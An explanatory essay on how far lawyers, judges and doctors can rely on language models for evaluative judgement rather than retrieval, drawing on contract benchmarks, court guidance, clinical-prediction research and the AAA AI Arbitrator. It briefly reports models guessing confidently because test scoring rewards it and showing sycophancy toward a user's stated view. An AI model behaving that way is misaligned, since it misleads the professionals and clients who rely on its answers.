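# How far professionals can rely on AI for evaluative judgement rather than information retrieval

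## What counts as retrieval and what counts as evaluation

Judges, doctors, lawyers, analysts and managers ask AI both what a document contains and what to make of it. AI here means language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which have learned from large amounts of text to produce answers in words. *Retrieval* means finding, extracting or restating what a source contains, and anyone who has the source can check the result against it. *Evaluation*, or evaluative judgement, means deciding how good, likely, strong or acceptable something is by weighing considerations. Often no document can show that an evaluation is right. Researchers, regulators and the professions disagree about how far professionals can rely on AI for evaluation, and the disagreement is hard to settle partly because one short conversation usually contains both retrieval and evaluation.

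### One contract, five steps

A lawyer's client, a chain of dental clinics, is about to sign a 60-page agreement with a company that will host its patient records. The lawyer uploads the agreement and asks a model which clauses limit the host's liability, and then whether the limit is acceptable for this client. To answer the first question, the model has to find the clauses, extract their wording and summarise them. To answer the second, it has to weigh the limit against the client's circumstances and decide what to do about it.

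Suppose clause 14 limits the host's liability to the fees of the previous twelve months, and a schedule at the back sets a separate, lower limit for lost data. When finding the clauses, the model can miss the schedule or report a limit that the agreement does not contain. A lawyer can easily expose an invented clause by looking for it in the agreement. If nobody notices the error, it creates what Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, call a "false risk ceiling", a cap on losses that a client may count on for months. A missed clause is harder to catch because somebody has to read the whole document to find it.

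Researchers can measure both errors using a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked 41 types of clause. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 102 of these contracts. GPT-4.1 wrongly returned "no related clause" at a rate of 7.1%, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at a rate of 1.1%. Yet Gemini had the lower overall score, 0.50 against 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed clauses, incomplete finds and false finds. On the full collection, Yadav and Gurugubelli found that GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and falsely reported 11.8% of those that were absent. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of present clauses and falsely reported 19.1% of absent ones. The two systems were about equally accurate overall, but a lawyer would need to reread the contract for clauses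 GPT-5.2 had missed and, with Gemini 3 Flash, check each clause it had reported. Newer models have replaced all four, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of error than of current rates.

An extraction error occurs when the model finds the right clause but copies it wrongly, for example by writing "twenty-four months" instead of "twelve" or omitting the exception at the end of the sentence. Comparing the answer with the text shows whether it is correct, but some clauses take more care to check. A cap of $5,000,000 is a single figure, whereas a promise to indemnify the buyer, "except as provided in Section 4.2", for products made before a certain date has several parts, and losing any one of them changes the obligation. In the same experiment, an AI grader with a strict rubric found fault with the content of about half the clauses that the models had correctly located. The share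 was 65 to 74% for amounts and obligations and 29 to 35% for dates and terms. The rubric failed any answer that lost an exception, so these rates are harsh, but every model had a higher rate for amounts and obligations than for dates and terms.

The next step is a summary, which might say, "The host's liability is capped at one year's fees." If clause 14 exempts fraud and breaches of confidentiality from the cap, that sentence misleads the client even though everything in it comes from the agreement. The lawyer can catch the omission only by going back to the clause. Summarising also means choosing which exceptions a busy reader needs to know, and even a search can involve a choice. *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for testing searches of contract clauses, includes the query "buyer-favorable cap on liability", which nobody can answer without a view of what favours a buyer. People therefore disagree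 about how clearly the steps can be separated.

To weigh the limit, the lawyer needs facts that appear nowhere in the agreement. Suppose the fees are $200,000 a year, a leak of patient records could cost the clinics $3 million, and their insurance would cover a third of that. A model without these facts can only go by what such contracts usually provide. It may call twelve months' fees a standard and acceptable limit, which could be wrong for this customer even if it is true of most. The lawyer can't find that mistake by checking the contract, and has to work out the exposure independently or ask a colleague who knows the client. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for joint work by people and AI agents, includes an invented example. A junior associate with an AI assistant approves a liability cap of twelve months' fees that looks standard. A partner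 then doubles the cap because the client belongs to a group for which the firm insists on different terms.

The last step is to decide whether to sign, negotiate or look for another host. An error at this step may never show, because a reckless deal looks shrewd if no data leaks. A careful decision can also still end in a loss.

### How a model produces its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. For example, after "the supplier's total liability shall not", the word "exceed" gets a high probability, and an amount is then likely to follow. The model writes a whole legal opinion this way. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for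 Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales, warns that the most likely combination of words is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

Which words are likely depends on training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on particular tasks and on answers that human raters preferred. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, improvements come increasingly from this later training. It can make a correct answer more likely than a merely common one, so knowing that a model predicts the next word is a poor guide to the quality of its answers.

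Training also helps to explain *hallucination*, a model's fluent statement that is false or has no source, such as an invented court case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to how developers train and score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. A model tuned to do well on such tests will learn to guess.

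Many professional tools add a search step. *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes *retrieval-augmented generation* as a system in which a retriever picks out relevant passages from a set of documents and a generator answers from them. For the clinics' agreement, the system would divide the 60 pages into passages, select the few that best match the question and give them to the model with the question. The model can then draw on the agreement's actual wording, and the lawyer gets a reference to open and read.

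The search may have missed the schedule at the back, and a passage it did find may not support the sentence that cites it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that an irrelevant document can enter the answer as if it were support, and that the error is harder to spot because the source really exists. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) report a cruder case in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, their survey of American federal judges. One judge's law clerk had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The researchers expect legal tools with access to case databases to reduce that risk, but they think errors such as a wrong summary of a court's holding are harder to remove. A search also can't answer the lawyer's second question, because no passage in the agreement deals with what these clinics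 can do without.

An AI model writes "Clause 14 limits liability to twelve months' fees" and "This limit is reasonable for a business of this size" in the same even prose, because the same process generates both. Hedges such as "probably" may not show which statement is weaker. In May 2026, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested hedging in five models that anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers asked 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without the detail that made it answerable, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and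 1 is perfect. The researchers had told the models to be concise, which may have suppressed some hedges.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. They estimated each model's confidence in a statement by posing the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. Different hedging phrases reflected similar levels of confidence, and the confidence behind them varied from one kind of task to another. A lawyer who reads "likely enforceable" in one answer and "possibly enforceable" in the next therefore learns little about which is safer to rely on.

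Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go much further, arguing that models track patterns in text and form no beliefs about the world, so their answers give people a feeling of knowing without the work of judging. A reply, *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), accepts the warning but rejects the comparison between human and machine thinking behind it. The first paper also observes that a search engine returned a list of documents and left the user to judge them, while a generated answer merges searching, selecting and explaining into one text. That observation holds whichever side is right. The quality of the judgement in a generated answer has to be tested, because it cannot be inferred from the mechanism alone.

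### Three kinds of evaluation

Evaluations differ in what could show them to be wrong. A diagnosis has a *ground truth*, an answer that someone can establish independently of the evaluator. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a doctor's diagnosis was right. Researchers can therefore score a model on many such cases.

No independent test can confirm an essay grade or a peer reviewer's verdict on a paper the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. But qualified people share a standard for these judgements and apply it with more or less agreement, so researchers can compare a model's verdicts with theirs. Legal review can be tested this way too. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) presents a model for Japanese law and includes a test where the model receives a clause from the other side and must list the client's risks, suggest points for negotiation and redraft the clause. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5,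 marks the answer against three to six points from official commentary. The Japanese model covered about half as much as Opus itself did, and was weakest on clauses that someone had altered to disadvantage the client. Such a checklist makes professional opinion measurable, but it gives no credit for a good point that the commentary omits.

Other evaluations require a choice between values. A patient may have to decide between an operation with a small risk of death and living with pain. Two doctors who agree on every probability may still recommend different options without either being mistaken, so their recommendations cannot be scored for accuracy.

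"Is this limit acceptable?" combines three questions, and a model that replies "Yes, this is acceptable" gives one answer to all of them. The first is whether a court would enforce the cap, which is a prediction that a judgment may one day confirm. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a test of clauses drafted by models, gives "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances" as an example of fluent wording with an extreme risk of being unenforceable. The second is whether twelve months' fees is a normal limit for hosting medical records, which depends on professional standards. The third is whether the clinics should accept a possible loss of millions in exchange for a cheaper host, which depends on how much risk their owners are willing to take.

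### The professional's position

Anyone can ask a model about a contract, but a lawyer owes duties to a client, holds a licence that a regulator can take away and puts their name to the advice. Doctors and judges are in a similar position, with duties to patients and the public. Under the English guidance, judges are "personally responsible" for material that goes out in their name, whatever tool helped to produce it.

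Some courts already set different rules for different AI tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred its district judges from using generative tools for decisions or legal reasoning, but allowed translation and administrative work if someone verifies the output. This division is close to the one between retrieval and evaluation. Guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary divides tasks differently. It lists summaries as a potentially useful task and advises against legal analysis, but it also advises against legal research where the judge cannot verify the results independently. Its test is whether the judge can check the answer, which rules out some retrieval.

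Professionals report using AI more for retrieval than for evaluation. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) summarises a 2026 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, in which 81% used AI in their work, more than twice the share in 2023. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care; 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The association's term, "augmented intelligence", may cover more than language models. Jaitley and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%, while 4.5% used AI to inform decisions and 1.8% (two judges) used it to make them. The small percentages are rough because so few judges replied, and judges may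 be reluctant to report using AI to make decisions, even anonymously. Some of the use reported as retrieval also involves evaluation. One judge who described the work as "legal research" asked AI broad, open-ended questions to help find "appropriate authority or precedent", and deciding which authority is appropriate is a legal judgement.

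## Three views on what professionals may delegate

Few people object if the dental clinics' lawyer asks a model to find the liability clauses and then checks the result. Professionals and scholars hold three broad views on whether the lawyer should also ask it if the liability limit is acceptable. Some would keep evaluation with the professional, however well the software performs. Others think professionals judge so unreliably that turning down a better evaluation harms the people they serve. A third group favours *second-opinion use*, in which the professional and the AI each assess the case and the professional compares the two assessments before deciding.

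### Keeping evaluation with the professional

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary applies this view in its guidance of 8 October 2025 for judges in England and Wales. The guidance accepts AI for summarising text, suggesting presentation topics and administrative work such as composing emails. It does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis, though judges may use it as a reminder of material they would recognise as correct, and then check that material against authoritative legal sources. The one reason given for not recommending it for legal analysis is that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Judges "must always read the underlying documents", so a summary can guide them through a file but cannot replace it.

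A better tool could overcome the objection to delegating legal analysis, which is about quality, but even a perfect summary would not fulfil the duty to read the documents. By August 2026 the objection about quality looked dated. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) reported that the best model scored nearly 89% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They also described a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in roughly 75% of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's answers. However, the questions were common hypotheticals, and a judge usually has to settle disputed evidence before doing any legal analysis.

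The judiciary has not revised the guidance since. On 9 October 2026 it published a companion document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which gives October 2025 as the date of the guidance's latest update. Under the statement, AI may support judicial decisions but not replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, this means AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A better model would not by itself loosen that rule, although the judges will keep their approach under review. The responsible judge must also have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, as quoted in Rose (2026), *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*.

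In practice the boundary is moving. The judiciary's pilots have covered chronologies and document analysis as well as summaries and transcripts. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges, reported in Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The assistants are to analyse case material, identify cases that are ready for trial and carry out legal research, a use the guidance does not recommend. The trial may still be compatible with the guidance, which mainly objects to research that a judge cannot verify, so an approved tool whose sources the judge can open might be acceptable. But identifying which cases are ready for trial requires some evaluation.

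American judges have stated the limit more briefly. A federal district judge told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI to supplement some of his work on a case about Texas election law. In February 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed a district court's ruling on a Texas election law. Writing for the court in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, Jones (2026) mentioned the interview in a footnote, but noted that it was uncertain whether the judge had been talking about this case. She quoted Senator Chuck Grassley's comment that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not perceive federal judges as outsourcing their judgement to AI tools.

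The footnote was not a ground for the reversal, and it gives no test for where assistance ends. A judge could describe a model as an adjunct whether asking it to set out both sides' arguments or asking it which side should win. Jones's concern about public perception would remain even if the model's answers were excellent. According to Ho and Martin, the administrators of the federal courts took a similar position in unpublished interim guidance of July 2025, which cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions.

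The best-known argument of principle against delegating judgement to computers comes from Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automated treatment. His book distinguishes deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He argued that people acquire judgement by having bodies, growing up among other people and facing human problems. A computer has none of that history, so he thought any intelligence it gained would be alien to human concerns. He concluded that computers ought not to be given tasks such as sentencing a defendant or treating a troubled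 patient, which require someone who can understand the person as a fellow human being. He granted that computers might sometimes reach the correct decision, but held that they would do so on grounds no human being should accept.

Better AI performance cannot refute this argument, because Weizenbaum grants it from the start. But the argument is weaker for some professional judgements than for others. A defendant facing prison has a plausible claim to be judged by someone who knows what prison would mean. A patient with an unexplained fever, however, may care far more about a correct diagnosis than about who makes it, and a company asking whether a liability cap is normal for its industry has little at stake in being understood as a person.

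Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes a related argument about judging. In a June 2026 article, summarised in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he wrote that AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". He thinks a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses belong in the decision, so someone checking AI material has to look for missing nuance and context as well as mistakes. He welcomes AI as an aid to judges working through the mass of documents in a complex fraud case. He also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine, which surveys and experiments could test.

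For other writers, the problem is the reasons behind a decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, supposes that an AI system could accurately predict how a good human judge would decide a case. The prediction would still come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and he holds that a valid judicial decision must rest on a different kind of rationale. Similarly, a clerk who could always guess the winner from the style of the briefs could not tell the loser why they lost. The argument depends on a disputed account of what language models do. The contrast with human judges is also open to question, since a judge may reach a result by instinct and write the reasons afterwards.

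In the article presented by Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), Nathalie Smuha points out that any claim that AI improves judging presupposes an ideal of good judging. Her own ideal draws on Martha Nussbaum's idea of "poetic justice" and includes some inherently human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. A test that scores only outcomes would not measure those virtues. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can present facts, summarise evidence and state the law like a judge, but denies that this amounts to judging.

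Not everyone concerned about due process would exclude AI from courts entirely. Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath, whose paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), propose a way to identify which parts of a court's work could use high-performing models without violating due process. Most of these arguments concern judges, who exercise public power over people who did not choose them, so they apply only partly to an analyst rating a bond or an editor assessing a manuscript.

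### Delegating where AI judges better

The opposing case begins with the record of human judgement. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast, either by a trained professional's judgement (clinical prediction) or by a fixed formula or table (statistical prediction). The studies covered outcomes such as success in training, reoffending after parole and recovery from mental illness. In nearly all of them, the statistical method did as well as the professionals or better.

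In one of the studies, Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors at the University of Minnesota with an equation for predicting students' first-year grades. The equation used only two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results and an interview, but predicted no better. William Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16%. The two were close in the rest.

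Part of the explanation is consistency. A formula always gives high-school rank the same weight, while a counsellor may give it more weight for one student than for another without a good reason. Professionals reply that they notice things no formula includes, and Meehl took the point seriously. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. However, professionals who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to do so too often, and many of their exceptions make the predictions worse.

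Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein extended the argument in *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that should agree, and distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. At one insurance company, they asked underwriters to price the same risks independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, for example when one quotes $9,500 and another $16,700. The book also describes a study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average.

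Their analysis uses a standard equation. If error is measured by squaring each miss and averaging the squares, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose underwriters quote $1,000 too little on average, with a standard deviation of $3,000. In millions, the error is 1 + 9 = 10, and noise accounts for nine tenths of it. A perfectly consistent system with the same bias would cut the error to 1. A perfectly consistent system that always quoted $4,000 too little would have an error of 16 and do worse than the people. Consistency is therefore worth having only if it does not come with a large enough bias to cancel the gain.

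Sentencing shows why Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein see a moral issue as well as a technical one. An offender who draws the harsher of two judges may serve years longer for no reason connected with the offence. A professional who refuses a method that would produce fewer errors exposes clients and patients to avoidable mistakes. The three writers still expect and want people to make the final decision on important matters. Most of their remedies are changes to how people work, such as having several people judge a case independently before they discuss it.

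The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, has gone further than most institutions in acting on this kind of argument. In November 2025 it launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. The parties upload their pleadings, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises each side's claims, with the elements of each claim and the evidence for it, and the parties check and correct the summary. The system then assesses the merits and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. According to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, the association trained the model on more than 1,500 real construction awards. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* stresses that both parties must choose the service, and that disputes otherwise follow the traditional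 procedure.

Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association, has argued publicly for the service. In the association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, she argues that people trust judges and arbitrators without being able to see how they reach their conclusions, despite decades of research on the limitations of human decision-making, whereas an AI system can be built so that others can audit it. In *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, a podcast transcript from the association, she also argued that the service could be fair to parties in a way that busy courts often cannot. Research on courts suggests that people accept bad news more readily when they feel heard, she said, and a system that restates a party's case and asks for corrections gives them that chance. As a justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, she had met many parties who complained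 that the lower court had not ruled on one of their issues. She expects the service to cut time and cost, and said that if users want to "unplug the human" at some point, the association can consider it.

The claim about auditing has merit. An examiner can give the system the same dispute a hundred times, or change only the nationality of a contractor, and see whether the award changes. A human arbitrator can't be tested this way because they would remember the case. The reasons in the draft award are weaker evidence, because a model generates them as text and they may leave out whatever decided the result, as a human arbitrator's reasons may. The association also compares the system's outcomes with those of experienced arbitrators, but this could not reveal an error that most of them share. A model trained on their past awards may well have learned the same error. McCormack also has an interest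 in the matter. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reports that she has since joined Clio, a legal AI company, to run its business with the judiciary.

This argument depends largely on consent. Two companies that want a quick ruling on a construction invoice can accept a risk that a court could not impose on a defendant. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, makes a similar proposal for minor court cases. He was about to contest a traffic ticket and wrote that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot", since a human judge might also be unfair. Where the parties have not agreed, a tribunal that relies on AI may have its decision set aside. A Canadian court set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect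 such reliance when the award contains no obvious sign, such as an invented case.

The evidence from Meehl to *Noise* supports formulas and rules, but it does not automatically apply to language models. Sarbin's equation took two numbers and always gave the same answer for the same student. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, or when the user rewords it. Ho and Martin cite research in which models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of legal words were extremely sensitive to exact phrasing. A language model may therefore bring back the variation that a formula removes.

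A statistician fits a formula to known outcomes and then tests it on new cases of the same kind. A language model learns from text, much of it written by the professionals whose judgement is in question, so its opinion on parole may reflect what people write about parole more than who goes on to reoffend. A formula uses only its chosen inputs, whereas a language model reads the whole file. It can therefore notice an unusual but decisive fact, such as the broken leg, but the applicant's writing style or the user's evident hopes can also influence its judgement. In Ho and Martin's replication of a court argument, one question contained a fabricated holding, which the model accepted and reasoned from.

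None of this shows that language models judge worse than formulas or people, only that somebody has to test them directly. Although Meehl's results do not transfer to language models, researchers can still use his method, which is to give a professional and a machine the same information about cases with known outcomes and count the errors each makes. Researchers now run such comparisons with language models, including in diagnosis and judging. A good result is evidence only about the model and the kind of case tested, and a new version may need a new test.

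### Comparing two opinions

Using AI for a second opinion relies more on the AI and the professional making different mistakes than on the AI being better. A tired lawyer overlooks a schedule on page 58, or gives too much weight to the last dispute that went badly. A model reads page 58 at the same speed as page 1, but may lack the information that the client's insurance has lapsed, and may cite a legal authority that does not exist. If each works alone, some of the errors on either side will show up as disagreements.

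Ho and Martin give an example in which a judge and an AI system each missed something the other found. Justice Stephen Breyer attached to a 2010 dissent a 43-page list of federal offices whose heads the president could remove only for cause. They gave the same task to STARA, a Stanford system that uses a language model to survey statutes. In under an hour it found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly met his criteria. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. A reader would have been better off with both lists than with either alone. The task was mostly retrieval, however, so anyone could settle a disagreement by opening the statute, whereas disagreements about whether an argument is persuasive take longer to settle.

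Judge Kevin Newsom, of another federal appeals court, has suggested something similar for interpretation. As Ho and Martin describe it, judges might use language models to help work out the ordinary meaning of a legal text, treating the model's reading as one piece of evidence among several. Medicine has long used two human readers in this way. In Britain's breast-screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel usually settles disagreements.

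Comparing a professional's answers with a model's exposes more of the professional's mistakes when the two tend to make different ones. Suppose each answers the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions and disagree on about 180. Reviewing those 180 would expose about 90 of the professional's 100 mistakes. But if both find the same cases difficult and are wrong together on 70, they will disagree on only 60, and the comparison will expose 30 of the professional's mistakes. On the other 70, the model's agreement may make the professional more confident in a wrong answer.

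The same point can be stated exactly for estimates of an amount, such as the damages a court might award. If two unbiased estimates each have variance σ² and their errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a tenth when the correlation is 0.8. It does not reduce a bias that both estimates share.

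Models and professionals do share some sources of error. A model has learned from professional writing, and it often works from the same file as the professional. Ho and Martin asked a model to draft questions for judges to ask at an oral argument, and the model divided its questions among the issues in roughly the same proportions as the parties' briefs. Judges often use a hearing to probe what the parties have avoided, and a second opinion that follows the briefs so closely will rarely point out what both sides left out.

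The professional and the model must also work separately if their errors are to be independent. The professional has to reach a view, and preferably write it down, before seeing the model's conclusion. The professional must not reveal that view to the model either, because models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with an opinion the user has shown. The English guidance suggests that judges may do best to see AI tools as a source of "non-definitive confirmation", but a judge who tells a model the answer and asks for confirmation gives up most of the independence that would make the confirmation useful.

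When the professional and the model disagree, the professional still has to work out who is right. In the example with independent errors, always keeping the original answer gains nothing from the 180 disagreements, and always switching to the model's answer leaves the model's 100 errors. But if re-examination leads the professional to correct 60 of the 90 mistakes and to abandon 15 of the 90 right answers, errors fall from 100 to 55: the 10 shared ones, 30 left uncorrected and 15 new ones. Re-examination takes time and further evidence, such as another test, a source to check or a colleague to ask. Trials of AI second opinions examine whether professionals manage to tell who is right.

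The model also has to be reasonably accurate on the kind of case in question. If it were wrong on 400 of the 1,000 questions, with errors still independent, it would disagree with the professional on 420, and the professional would be mistaken in only 60 of those. Few people would keep investigating disagreements carefully at that rate. When the question turns on values, a disagreement need not mean that either is mistaken, though the second opinion can still include a consideration that the first one missed.

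### Where the views part

The deepest disagreement is over whether accuracy could ever be enough to justify delegating a decision to AI. Weizenbaum and Ebrahimi Afrouzi would leave the decision to a person even if the machine's answers were correct. Someone persuaded by Meehl would treat a fair test on real outcomes as close to decisive, at least for predictions. The English judges have taken both positions. They advise against using AI for legal analysis because of the quality of current chatbots, but their ban on letting AI determine outcomes does not depend on that quality. Supporters of second opinions can leave the question open, because a model can be useful to them without being more accurate than the professional, as long as it makes different errors.

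Writers also compare AI with different alternatives. Smuha compares it with an ideal of good judging. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare methods of judgement with working underwriters and judges, whom they find inconsistent. The choice of comparison matters most where professionals are scarce. Someone who would otherwise wait a year for a hearing, or go without advice, may reasonably accept an evaluation much worse than an excellent lawyer's.

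Another dispute concerns reasons. McCormack values an award that explains "why the answer is A and not B" and that others can audit. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would reply that an explanation is not enough if something else produced the answer. Whether the origin of an explanation matters depends largely on what the explanation is for. A client deciding whether to sign a contract can test an argument on its merits, whatever its origin. A prisoner is entitled to know why a court imposed the sentence, and a plausible argument that played no part in the decision does not explain that.

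Sumption expects people to resent an adverse ruling from a machine, while McCormack expects them to accept one if the process has shown that their case was understood. Both could be right about different disputes, since two construction companies that chose the service have agreed to the risk and a defendant in a criminal court has not.

All three arrangements can end with a professional's signature, but in daily work they differ most clearly in who looks at the case first. An English judge must read the documents even if a summary is available. An AAA arbitrator receives a finished draft award and decides whether to change it. In second-opinion use, the professional reaches a conclusion before reading the model's. For the clinics' contract, a lawyer who reserves evaluation would let the model find clause 14 and the schedule, then work out alone whether the clinics can bear the loss. If tests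 had shown that the model's recommendations were better than lawyers' own, a lawyer willing to delegate would start from its recommendation and depart from it only because of a fact the model lacked, such as the limit on the clinics' insurance. A lawyer who wanted a second opinion would write "not acceptable below $2 million", give the model the same facts without that figure, and investigate if the model gave a different one.

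## Whether finding information can be separated from judging it

A lawyer can leave the search to a model and keep the evaluation only if the model finds everything relevant without filtering it by importance. Current models are good at finding stated facts, especially in documents the user supplies. But when they search and summarise, they also select which facts the lawyer sees. Experiments on company filings also suggest that a model can quote a fact correctly and still fail to use it in its recommendation.

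### How reliable retrieval is

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three AI research products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, first appeared in 2024 and is the best-known measurement of such tools. All three products search a legal database and answer from what they find. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers wrote more than 200 questions, registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it, and found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or gave an answer without proper support more than 60% of the time.

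Newer measurements use different tests, so nobody can subtract one rate from another to see how much the tools have improved. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures what models do when they don't know something. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its test has 3,000 questions with open answers, which cover law, health, business, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

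wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers, so it shows how often a model guesses when it could have declined to answer. In late 2026 it was 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis's November figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, was 59%. On an earlier version of the test, the rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

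A model with a rate of 59% can still be wrong on only a small share of questions. If it answers 80% correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it is wrong on about 12% of all questions. A second model that answers half correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest is wrong on only 2%, but leaves 48% without a full answer. A researcher looking for leads might prefer the first model because it answers more questions correctly, while a doctor with no time to check might prefer the second because it guesses less often. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best overall score, answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model was wrong on about 12% of the questions, more than half of those it did not get right.

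These questions test what a model remembers. Lawyers more often give the model the documents, and on one recent test, models that had the documents rarely invented material. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark that Harvey, a legal AI company, released in May 2026, in which a model receives a client's file and must produce a piece of legal work. Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 120 private tasks and checks the finished work against the file. It reports that the best models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about one per 33 tasks.

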